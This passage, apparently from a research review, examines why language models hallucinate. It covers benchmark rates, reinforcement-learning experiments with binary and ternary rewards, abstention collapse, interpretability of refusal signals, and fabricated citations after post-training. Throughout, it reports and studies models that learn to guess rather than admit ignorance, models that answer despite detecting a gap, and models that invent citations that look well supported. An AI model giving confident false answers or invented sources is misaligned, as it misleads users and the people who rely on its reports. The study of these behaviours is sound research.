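Google's Gemini 4 models had even lower hallucination rates. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard at the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%, both at their high setting. Carbon also had the best net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%.

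Fable's accuracy and net score imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Fable gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers per hundred questions than Carbon. The gaps between o1 and o3 on PersonQA were similar, but Fable and Carbon come from different companies and probably differ in what they know. A user who values a right answer at least twice as much as avoiding a wrong one would do slightly better with Fable, and most others would do better with Carbon.

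Argon's 4% hallucination rate may also reflect more abstention. Its net score was outside the top three, so it was at most 46, Fable's score. Together, these figures mean that Argon got no more than about half of the questions right, fewer than Carbon did. Argon is still far from the small models that get low rates by answering almost nothing.

The October 2026 version of the test is harder and most models score lower on it, so easier questions don't explain the improvement since 2025. Models also don't seem to have memorized the published questions, because the average difference in net score between public and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models.

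Models still often fail to object to questions with nonsensical premises. BullshitBench has 100 such questions, including one about how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 clearly objected to about 45% of them, roughly the same as GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). The Pro version clearly objected to only about 35%. Claude models led this ranking, even though Fable gives wrong answers to far more AA-Omniscience questions than Carbon does. Rejecting a bad question and admitting ignorance of a fact therefore seem to be partly separate skills in commercial models too.

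### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more as a class

The results don't support a general claim that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning models. On PersonQA, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had hallucination rates between those of o1 and o3. In summaries, R1 hallucinated far more than V3, while o3-mini hallucinated less than either GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

Hallucination rates also vary more between reasoning models than they change when reasoning is switched on in any single model. Among the models that Fan and colleagues ran with reasoning on and search off, average rates ranged from 54% for GPT-5.2 to 80% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The largest change from switching reasoning on was a 7-point drop.

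The two results that caused alarm in 2025 seem to have had different explanations. o3 attempted many questions about people that o1 had left unanswered, and R1 added outside information to summaries. Neither behavior became the norm for later reasoning models. The setting also mattered, because the highest rates come from tests of obscure facts or exact citations without search. Many users now have search, so they will see fewer invented references, though the sources may still not support what the model writes.

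None of this rules out right-or-wrong rewards as a cause of hallucination. Companies don't release versions of their models trained without these rewards, so outsiders can't measure how the rewards affected a model such as o3. One stage of training can also make a model abstain less and another can reverse the change, in which case a good score on AA-Omniscience would hide the earlier loss. The before-and-after experiment by Shi and colleagues is therefore better evidence about the rewards than any ranking of commercial models, even though it used small models.

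## Experiments that reward abstention above error

Researchers can isolate the effect of a reward by training copies of one model on the same questions with the same algorithm and changing only the reward. If right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing, a copy that is rewarded more for abstaining than for an error should guess less than one trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

### One group under two rewards

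In the earlier group of eight rollouts, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the binary reward gave each error and each abstention an advantage of −0.38. If a right answer instead earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The right answer then has an advantage of +2.12, each wrong answer −0.71 and each abstention +0.71. The six answers have a combined advantage of −1.41, and the update makes abstaining more likely.

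The table gives the advantage of each abstention in other groups with six attempts and two abstentions.

| Right answers among six attempts | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 1 | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The ternary reward discourages abstention as strongly as the binary reward when the model always solves the question. The ternary reward starts to favour abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a one-point penalty. The two rewards differ most in the top row, where the binary reward produces no update.

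### The same model with a binary and a ternary reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with both rewards on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them with and without retrieved documents. Gao and colleagues ran the same comparison with the same two models on Natural Questions. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

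| Model and test | Before training | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG without documents | 40 / 45 / 15 | 43 / 57 / 0 | 39 / 16 / 45 |
| Llama, CRAG with documents | 49 / 44 / 8 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 57 / 19 / 24 |
| Qwen, CRAG without documents | 31 / 48 / 21 | 35 / 65 / 0 | 25 / 9 / 66 |
| Qwen, CRAG with documents | 49 / 38 / 13 | 54 / 45 / 1 | 50 / 17 / 32 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 39 / 55 / 6 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 35 / 12 / 54 |
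| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23 / 45 / 33 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 12 / 5 / 83 |

In all six comparisons, the binary reward raised accuracy and nearly eliminated abstention. The ternary reward raised abstention above its starting level and cut wrong answers by more than half. This is strong evidence that the reward determines whether these models guess. However, wrong answers fell under the binary reward in two of the six cases because the model had become better at answering, so a binary reward doesn't always produce more errors.

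In Gao and colleagues' training curves for the binary reward, abstention fell to zero early, while accuracy kept rising for the rest of the run. Qwen also stopped abstaining on a set of biomedical questions outside the training data, where it had abstained 22% of the time before training.

The number of right answers lost in exchange for fewer errors varied a lot. On CRAG without documents, Llama gave 4 fewer right answers per hundred questions with the ternary reward than with the binary one, and 41 fewer wrong ones. On Natural Questions, Qwen gave 25 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones. Both results are improvements if a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good, but a user who cares less about errors might well prefer Qwen trained with the binary reward.

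Wei and colleagues also found that abstention rose during training in groups that contained only errors and abstentions, and fell in groups that contained abstentions and at least one right answer. The ternary reward doesn't penalize abstention in every group of the second type, although they describe it that way. In the worked example, the abstentions gain even though one rollout is right. Still, the trend suggests that the models were learning where to abstain as well as how often.

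### Changing the size of the incentive

If penalizing errors discourages guessing, a larger penalty should discourage it more. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each error penalty. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 nearly halved the errors of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. With a penalty of 10, the model got only 2.75% of the problems wrong, but it abstained on 34% and got about 63% right, compared with 88.6% right with no penalty.

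On the logic puzzles, each model outscored the others, or came close, when the penalty for errors was near the one used in its training. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 still averaged 0.56 points when the penalty was 20. As one would expect from the threshold formula, no single model was best at every penalty.

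Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, instead fixed the penalty for an error at one point and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on medical questions with four options plus "I don't know". If an abstention earns r, answering earns more on average when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The cells again show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

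| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The rewards in the top row are equivalent to formula scoring. Adding 0.5 to each reward and dividing by 1.5 gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1/3 for an error, which is the traditional rule for four-option questions. Human candidates leave many questions blank under that rule, but neither model left any blank. This fits the expectation that reinforcement learning gives a model no natural caution.

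The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But the change in Granite is far too large to be due to chance. When the abstention reward rose from −0.25 to 0, its abstention rate went from 7% to 78%, and its number of right answers fell by two-thirds.

### Models that stop answering altogether

In the bottom row, Granite abstains on every question, which is the most serious failure of ternary rewards. Once every rollout in a group is "I don't know", the group produces no update, and the model can't learn whether it could have answered the question.

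Gao and colleagues found that their fixed ternary reward reduced accuracy early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. At the smallest, 64, the model soon abstained on everything. They trace this to groups containing only errors and abstentions, which are common early on. Even when models didn't abstain on everything, they abstained more on other tasks. Llama's abstention rate on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, rose from 2% to 28%, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 53%.

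Che and colleagues analysed the collapse mathematically in August 2026. In the models they analyse, it requires three conditions:

- answering every question loses points on average;
- the decisions on different questions depend on a shared internal signal with a limited range;
- the model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on half its questions and a 20% chance on the other half. A correct answer earns one point, an error loses three, and abstaining earns 0. Answering everything then averages −0.7 points per question, abstaining on everything averages 0, and answering only the easy half averages 0.4. If training mainly adjusts one general tendency to answer, it first makes the model abstain more on both halves, which steadily raises the average reward from −0.7 towards 0. The run therefore looks successful to a developer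 who watches only the average reward.

Their experiments support this explanation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions and tested it on 500 easy ones it hadn't trained on. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering these fell from almost 100% to below 1%, though when they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The reward signal from the hard questions caused the drop. When they removed only that signal in a control run, the model kept answering the easy questions.

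A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates, then answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more before it began answering again. A collapse may be temporary, but few developers would keep such a run going long enough to find out. Collapse may also have been easier to produce in these experiments than in ordinary training, because Che and colleagues chose a question mixture in which answering everything would lose points and restricted the first word of each response to one of two options, answer or refuse. They didn't test refusals that come after a page of reasoning.

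The first condition helps explain the other experiments. Before training, 48% of the answers Granite attempted were right, below the thresholds of 50% and 65% at which it largely or entirely stopped answering. Qwen3 started at 71%, above both thresholds, and kept answering most questions. On Natural Questions, where the threshold was 50%, Llama started at 41% and Qwen2.5 at 34%, and Qwen2.5 ended up abstaining much more than Llama. A model that knows less should abstain more anyway, so this pattern doesn't prove that any of them abstained too much. Bottman and Oblomkov's result on grade-school mathematics also fits this pattern, since no model collapsed if answering earned more on average than abstaining.

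When answers have become rare, GRPO can bring back some of the guessing that a penalty for errors was meant to prevent. If seven of eight rollouts abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. A lone right answer has an advantage of +2.65. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a penalty of 9 to require 90%.

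### Avoiding collapse without losing abstention

A model that abstains on nearly everything early in training can still learn to answer easier questions. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, the model trained with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers was abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles after about 80 updates. By update 300, it was abstaining on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the harder ones. The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

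Gao and colleagues try to prevent collapse with KARL, a method in which the reward for abstaining depends on the group. Abstaining earns 1 if no rollout in the group is right and −1, the same as an error, otherwise. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this group-dependent reward and the other half use a binary reward, so that the model keeps trying to answer. In the second, all the questions use the group-dependent reward.

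With KARL, Llama got 43% of Natural Questions right and 17% wrong, compared with 35% and 12% under the fixed ternary reward. Qwen got 26% right and 24% wrong, compared with 12% and 5%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, KARL raises Llama's net score from about 23 to 26 but lowers Qwen's from about 7 to 2. KARL is better for both models on the score Gao and colleagues use, which penalizes heavy abstention.

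In their tests of the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining when all the questions used a purely binary reward, and the second stage couldn't restore the behaviour because no rollout contained an abstention to reward. Jha and colleagues had the same problem on open-ended mathematics, where Granite had abstained on only 0.03% of problems to begin with. They fine-tuned it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems but got only 35% right, compared with 66% without the fine-tuning. A developer who wants to reward abstention therefore has to do so before it disappears, or teach it again and lose some accuracy.

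### Solving first and deciding later what to submit

Chen and Li argue in a November 2026 paper that developers should keep the binary reward and deal with abstention after training. They worry that a model that avoids hard questions never gets the practice it needs to solve them.

They illustrate this with their two-probability model, where a is the chance of attempting a question and q the chance that an attempt is right. Suppose q starts at 0.2, each error loses one point, and the model gets better at solving half as fast as it changes how often it attempts. If a starts at 0.5, q passes the 50% threshold while the model is still attempting questions, and the model eventually solves everything. If a starts at 0.25, the model stops attempting questions first, and q never gets past about 0.31. The dividing line is at a = 0.36, whereas a binary reward has no dividing line.

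They then trained Qwen3-8B on the same mathematics problems with different rewards and a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The last column gives the net score, right answers minus wrong ones, after they applied the same filter to every model's answers.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Net score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 10.6% | – |
| Binary | 41.4% | 18.9% | 26.8 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 21.8 |
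| Penalty of 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 19.6 |
| Penalty of 1, abstention option in the prompt | 33.4% | 18.2% | 21.2 |

Training with a one-point penalty barely changed the model. Its responses ran out of tokens on 58% of the problems, compared with 36% for the version trained with binary rewards, so it avoided errors mostly by not finishing.

The filter scores each answer by how improbable the model found its tokens. The score is the average negative log probability of the least probable tenth of the tokens after the reasoning. The developer sets a cutoff by running the model on problems with known answers. For example, to keep wrong submissions to 6.5% of all problems, the cutoff can let through at most 18 wrong answers on 300 such problems. This keeps the expected rate of wrong submissions below the target if new problems resemble those 300. The filter needs only one response per question, and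 the developer can change the target without retraining the model.

With the filter, the binary model submitted right answers to 33.9% of the problems and wrong ones to 7.1%. That was more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the unfiltered model trained with a one-point penalty. The binary model still did better when that model was filtered too. At the 4,000-token limit, the binary model had the higher net score in all twelve comparisons, which covered two sets of problems, three forms of penalty and two error targets.

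The result is less general than those twelve comparisons suggest. Chen and Li trained each penalty model only once, and some of the differences on the harder problem set could be due to chance. On that set, with an 8,000-token limit, the filtered binary model kept four points fewer right answers than the filtered penalty model. A cutoff also doesn't always work on new material. One cutoff chosen for the training subject let through every complete answer that a smaller model gave to the harder problems.

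The argument for keeping a binary reward is also much stronger for mathematics than for obscure facts, because a model can't discover those facts by practising reasoning. The filter is separate from the model, so anyone who runs the model without it gets all the guesses. Che and colleagues favour a similar separation. Their model always answers during training, earns a reward for stating its confidence accurately, and withholds low-confidence answers only once it is in use.

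### Training on a stated confidence target

Training with a fixed penalty gives a model one threshold, whereas the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose would set different thresholds for different questions. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model to adjust its threshold by putting a randomly chosen penalty in each prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models.

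*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) examines an earlier attempt in which a model behaved almost identically whatever confidence target it was given. The paper attributes this to the same division by the standard deviation that weakens large penalties during a collapse. If four rollouts are wrong and four abstain, their advantages are −1 and +1 respectively, whether the target is 50% or 90%. The target affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

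Their method, published in October 2026, drops the division. Without it, a 90% target would dominate the updates because its penalty is 9, so they gradually scale down the rewards for high targets during training. By the end, a right answer under a 90% target earns 0.1 and an error loses 0.9. The threshold is still 90%, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is better.

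A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics and multi-paragraph questions and tested on eight benchmarks, including SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. As the target increased from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a binary reward or a fixed ternary reward hardly responded to the target. A 30-billion-parameter model also learned to follow the target.

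The model follows the direction of the instruction better than its exact value. With a 90% target, it averaged 81% right, so it answered too often on at least some benchmarks. The earlier failure suggests one reason finished models respond poorly to stated penalties. Even if a developer includes the right penalties in training, a routine step in the algorithm could remove most of their effect.

### The step from small models to frontier ones

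Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the reward can cause guessing. Changing the reward while keeping the model and questions the same was enough to remove abstention, preserve it or make it universal, and two teams independently found that binary rewards eliminated abstention. But a frontier model that guesses wasn't necessarily trained with a binary reward, since Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on answers alone can also remove abstention.

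It is less clear how large the effect would be in a frontier model. The largest model in these experiments had 30 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. The tests mainly used short factual questions and math problems with known answers. Mohamadi et al. and Jha et al. told their models in every prompt that they could abstain, which ordinary users seldom do.

Larger models know more, which should make collapse less likely if the training questions stay the same. But developers prefer questions that a model can't yet solve reliably, and a model that answers all of those loses points. Che and colleagues report that at least 33 of more than 36 frontier models had negative scores on AA-Omniscience. They infer that training on such questions with a one-point penalty would at first push most of those models towards abstaining. Newer models score much better, so this may no longer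 be true of the best ones at that penalty, but it could still be true at the higher penalties suited to medicine or law.

A laboratory could settle much of this by training two copies of a large model, changing only the reward for abstaining, and publishing each copy's shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. No laboratory has published such a comparison for a frontier model.

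## How much of the hallucination the incentive explains

The reward experiments show that a model will guess more if abstaining earns no more than an error. They don't show how many of a finished model's false statements come from this incentive, because a model that guesses someone's birthday must also not know it. The number of false statements a better incentive could prevent depends partly on whether the model can tell when it doesn't know a fact.

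### Three conditions for a wrong answer

A model that gives a false birthday usually lacks the date, fails to detect that it lacks it, and answers anyway. A model can also detect that it lacks the answer and still give one, as reasoning models often did on unanswerable questions.

Let m be the share of questions on which the model lacks the fact, and d the chance that it detects this. Let a be the chance that it answers after detecting the gap, and b the chance that it answers without detecting it. If nearly all of these answers are wrong, the share of questions with a wrong answer is

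m × [d × a + (1 − d) × b].

Suppose a model lacks the answer to 60 of 100 questions and detects this for 40 of the 60. It still answers 30 of those 40, as well as the 20 for which it doesn't detect the gap, so it gives 50 wrong answers. The table shows how many would remain after different improvements.

| Change | Wrong answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | – |
| The model abstains whenever it detects a gap | 20 | 30 |
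| It detects every gap but answers as often after detecting one | 45 | 5 |
| It detects every gap and abstains | 0 | 50 |
| It has all the facts | 0 | 50 |

The reductions don't add up to 50, because each condition matters only when the others hold. The percentage of hallucination that the incentive causes therefore means little without a statement of what stays fixed.

A right-or-wrong reward acts directly on a and b, the two probabilities of answering. It can't supply a birthday that the model never saw. It also doesn't favour getting better at telling good guesses from bad ones, since every guess is worth submitting when errors carry no penalty. With a penalty, telling them apart earns points, so a different reward might improve this detection as well as restraint.

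### Missing facts and misused facts

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination begins in pretraining, so they don't claim that grading alone causes it. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 access to search halved its hallucination rate on HalluHard without changing its training reward. This is the best evidence that missing information contributes to hallucination in finished products.

A model can also have the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In the names-only version of the test, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Models still made many errors when they could correctly answer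 separate questions about the relevant facts.

A second set of 500 questions covers everyday choices in which the tempting option is impossible. An example would be whether to walk or drive to a nearby garage to have the car's tyres changed. The Gemini model made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

Both tests require the model to choose one of two options, so the lack of credit for abstaining can't explain the errors. Hu and colleagues attribute them to associations that are common in the pretraining text and outweigh the decisive detail in the question. Their experiments support this better than their theorem does. The theorem assumes that the question's wording doesn't shift the model's preference between the two options, which comes close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain.

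### How a model recognizes what it knows

Some of the most direct evidence on recognition comes from experiments on the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this model declines to answer by default. A group of features is active for any question and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When the question names someone familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses that default and the model answers.

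The model declined to answer about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention if the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. This could explain why the models in HalluHard tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers but made up answers about real, obscure ones. A better incentive would help only indirectly here, because the fault is in the signal that switches off the refusal.

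In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced features in a simplified replacement for the model, then tested the main steps in the original. They present their cases as proof that mechanisms such as the misfiring signal exist, but can't say how many of Claude's hallucinations come from it.

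A model's signal of whether it recognizes something seems to originate in pretraining. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found directions in a base model's internal activity that indicate whether it recognizes a person or a film. Adjusting the same directions in the chat version made it refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. The paper concludes that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, post-training only has to connect recognition to the decision to answer, and a reward could affect that connection.

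*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite default. The small models it examines normally try to answer, and they answer falsely when they lack the relevant fact. Their internal direction for refusal consists mostly of features for apologetic, polite or official language, and its causal effect comes from a single feature that produces the opening word. Refusal in these models therefore looks more like a style of reply than a response to detecting that a fact is missing.

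Both results may be right, because the models were trained differently. Anthropic attributes Claude's refusals to training against hallucination, and the small models may have had less of it. If so, whether a model refuses by default depends partly on what developers reward. Neither study compares a model before and after training on right-or-wrong rewards, so it is unknown whether such rewards weaken the default refusal, the recognition signal or both.

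### Imitating another model's reasoning

The way developers teach a model to reason could also affect hallucination. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared released reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They grouped the reasoning models by training method: imitation of long reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or imitation alone. The table gives percentage accuracy for two pairs of models from each group.

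| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
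| Imitation only | Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Distill Llama 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.3 70B → R1 Distill Llama 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it. But they measured only accuracy, which can't distinguish false answers from abstentions. In one of their examples of hallucination, a model repeated an invented line of television dialogue until it ran out of space and never gave an answer.

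The incentive also doesn't explain DeepMath-Zero's 20-point drop in accuracy on TriviaQA. A model that guesses instead of abstaining should get slightly more questions right, because some guesses succeed. The drop may instead come from damage to the model's ability to recall facts or finish its answers. Repetitive loops explain part of the drop, but a judging model found them in only 15% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses. In another 4%, it found a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

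The comparison of training methods is also less controlled than the three categories suggest. Yao and colleagues didn't train any of the models, and the released models differ in data and amount of training as well as method. One of the four models in the full-sequence group, Qwen3-32B, was compared with itself with reasoning switched off, so that pair tests the effect of reasoning before an answer, not of training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* treats the question of whether fully trained reasoning models hallucinate more as still debated.

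The paper also claims that training with one stage alone partly erases information about uncertainty from a model's internal activity. If true, this would matter a great deal for recognition. The evidence is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from this activity whether the model will answer correctly. However, nine of the ten published probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a copying error. One of them is 15.5%, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The claim may still be true, but these figures can't support it.

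### Longer reasoning and longer answers

If long reasoning itself caused hallucination, models should hallucinate less with reasoning switched off. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on questions about a simulated grid world whose true state is known. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort, mostly because its error rate on causal questions rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

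*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on terms and entities that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in other models. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the model often ran past its token limit at medium and high effort.

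The reasoning models in *PhantomBench* were more likely than other models to abstain when asked whether an invented thing exists, but much more likely to fail when asked for its meaning, date or place. They seem to detect the problem but answer anyway, as with the reasoning models in AbstentionBench.

Longer answers, as distinct from longer reasoning, can also raise the chance of a falsehood. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with 5 claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance, even though the model's knowledge and its error rate per claim are unchanged. Answer length doesn't explain o3's extra errors on short questions, which came with fewer abstentions. A binary reward on a boxed answer doesn't depend on how many claims surround it, so it can't directly account for longer answers. Preference training can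 make answers longer if raters or reward models score detailed answers higher.

### Fabricated citations before and after post-training

Preference training might also favour answers that look well supported, because a rater who doesn't check the sources can't tell an invented reference from a real one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered predictions based on this idea before querying any model, and then tested them. He wrote 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concern well-known sources, a third concern real but rarely cited ones, and a third have no real source.

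He put each question, with four different prompts, to twelve open models: the base, fine-tuned, preference-trained and final versions of OLMo 2 and of two sizes of Tülu 3. He then used database searches and a language-model judge to determine which citations were real.

On the questions about rarely cited sources, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. With three more models included, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Part of the reason is that base models seldom cite anything. On average, about 15% of their responses contained a citation, compared with about 80% for the final models, so the low starting figure doesn't show that base models avoid fabricating citations.

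Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, the rise was not steepest for rarely cited sources, where a real reference exists but the model probably hasn't memorized it. With twelve versions, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. This counts against his specific hypothesis more than against preference rewards in general, because a rater who never checks sources would reward an invented one equally on any kind of question, which should produce a broad rise.

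The timing of the rise in fabricated citations suggests that right-or-wrong rewards had little to do with it. The odds of a fabricated citation were 10 times as high as in the base models after fine-tuning, 17 times as high after preference training, and still 17 times as high in the final versions. For both Tülu models, the last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses right-or-wrong rewards. Heavier reasoning training could have a different effect.

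Changing only the prompt had a large effect on fabrication. In the twelve-version analysis, asking for at least two citations raised fabrication in the post-trained models from 34% to 74%. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%, so length explains some of the increase but not most of it. One base model, Qwen2.5-72B, also fabricated more when asked for citations (48% to 72%), while the other three fabricated less.

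To find out what a careless rater might reward, Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features such as the number and format of citations. It scored the post-trained response higher in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both responses had the same number of citations. The preference therefore came mostly from the number of citations, and realistic-looking details added almost nothing. This scoring model was not the one used to train Tülu or OLMo. Half of the responses it was trained on came from post-trained models, so it may only have learned to recognize post-trained text.

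The absolute rates are also uncertain. In a check of 150 citations, the judge caught 78% of those that Naboulsi, the only labeller, had marked as fabricated. More importantly, he didn't change any reward. As he acknowledges, models that have learned to follow instructions could invent sources because someone asked for them, without any reward for looking well supported. He therefore answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven".

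### Whether a model has an alternative to guessing

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer has no access to the world and continues text according to statistical associations, producing something plausible where the training text is sparse. "The model does not choose between answering and not answering", they write, so it makes no sense to say that rewards lead it to guess. They see hallucination as an inevitable result of the architecture.

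A model must always output some text, but that text can be "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to abstain, which they describe as a linguistic pattern that appears in contexts resembling those where the model learned it. The incentive explanation needs little more than this. If training can make that pattern more or less common, rewards can affect how often a model answers falsely, as the experiments with ternary rewards found. One small transformer ended up abstaining on every question in a medical test, which made it useless but also meant it made no false statements there.

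Their stronger point is that a model can't tell when to abstain, because a low token probability reflects a lack of similar text and not an awareness of ignorance. But useful abstention only requires an internal signal that correlates with being right. A barometer, for example, helps people decide whether to take an umbrella, though it has no beliefs about the weather.

Such a correlation seems to exist. GPT-5-mini, for example, mostly abstained on SimpleQA questions it would have got wrong. Naboulsi trained a probe on the internal activity of the smaller Tülu model, and it separated fabricated citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on new questions. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, so the signal may be specific to them. The first probe's result also doesn't show that the model represents a source as fake.

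Ackermann and Emanuilov tested what they call a Licensing Oracle, a program that checks each answer against a structured database and withholds any it can't confirm. On questions about US rivers and about philosophers, no false answers got through. They take this as proof that the cause is architectural. But a filter that passes only statements found in an accurate database will block false ones whatever caused them, just as a spellchecker can catch misspellings without revealing why people make them. They also say that false answers continued after prompting and fine-tuning had made abstention available. This shows that those measures were incomplete, but not that a reward would have no effect.

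Their argument is more convincing as a claim about the limits of incentives. Rewards can't give a model facts it never learned, and no experiment has produced a model that abstains on exactly the right questions. Where an error would be serious and a reliable database exists, checking answers against it makes sense whichever explanation is right.

### What the incentive predicts and what it doesn't

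A theory gains more support from a result it predicts than from one it merely allows. The table sorts the main findings by whether the incentive theory predicts or only allows them when training uses a right-or-wrong reward.

| Finding | Relation to the incentive | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention falls under a binary reward and rises under a ternary one | predicted | – |
| Making "I don't know" the right answer to some training problems restores abstention | predicted | – |
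| o3 abstained less than o1, with more right and more wrong answers | allowed | other differences in training |
| Models score below zero when told of large penalties | allowed | poor recognition of what they know |
| Stated confidence stays too high | allowed | earlier training |
| Post-trained models fabricate more citations | allowed | preference rewards, instruction following |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone removes abstention | not predicted | examples that never abstain |
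| Some reasoning models lose accuracy on factual questions | not predicted | lost recall, repetitive loops |
| Models misuse facts they can recall | not predicted | stronger associations from pretraining |
| R1 adds true but unsupported details to summaries | not predicted | a habit of adding information |

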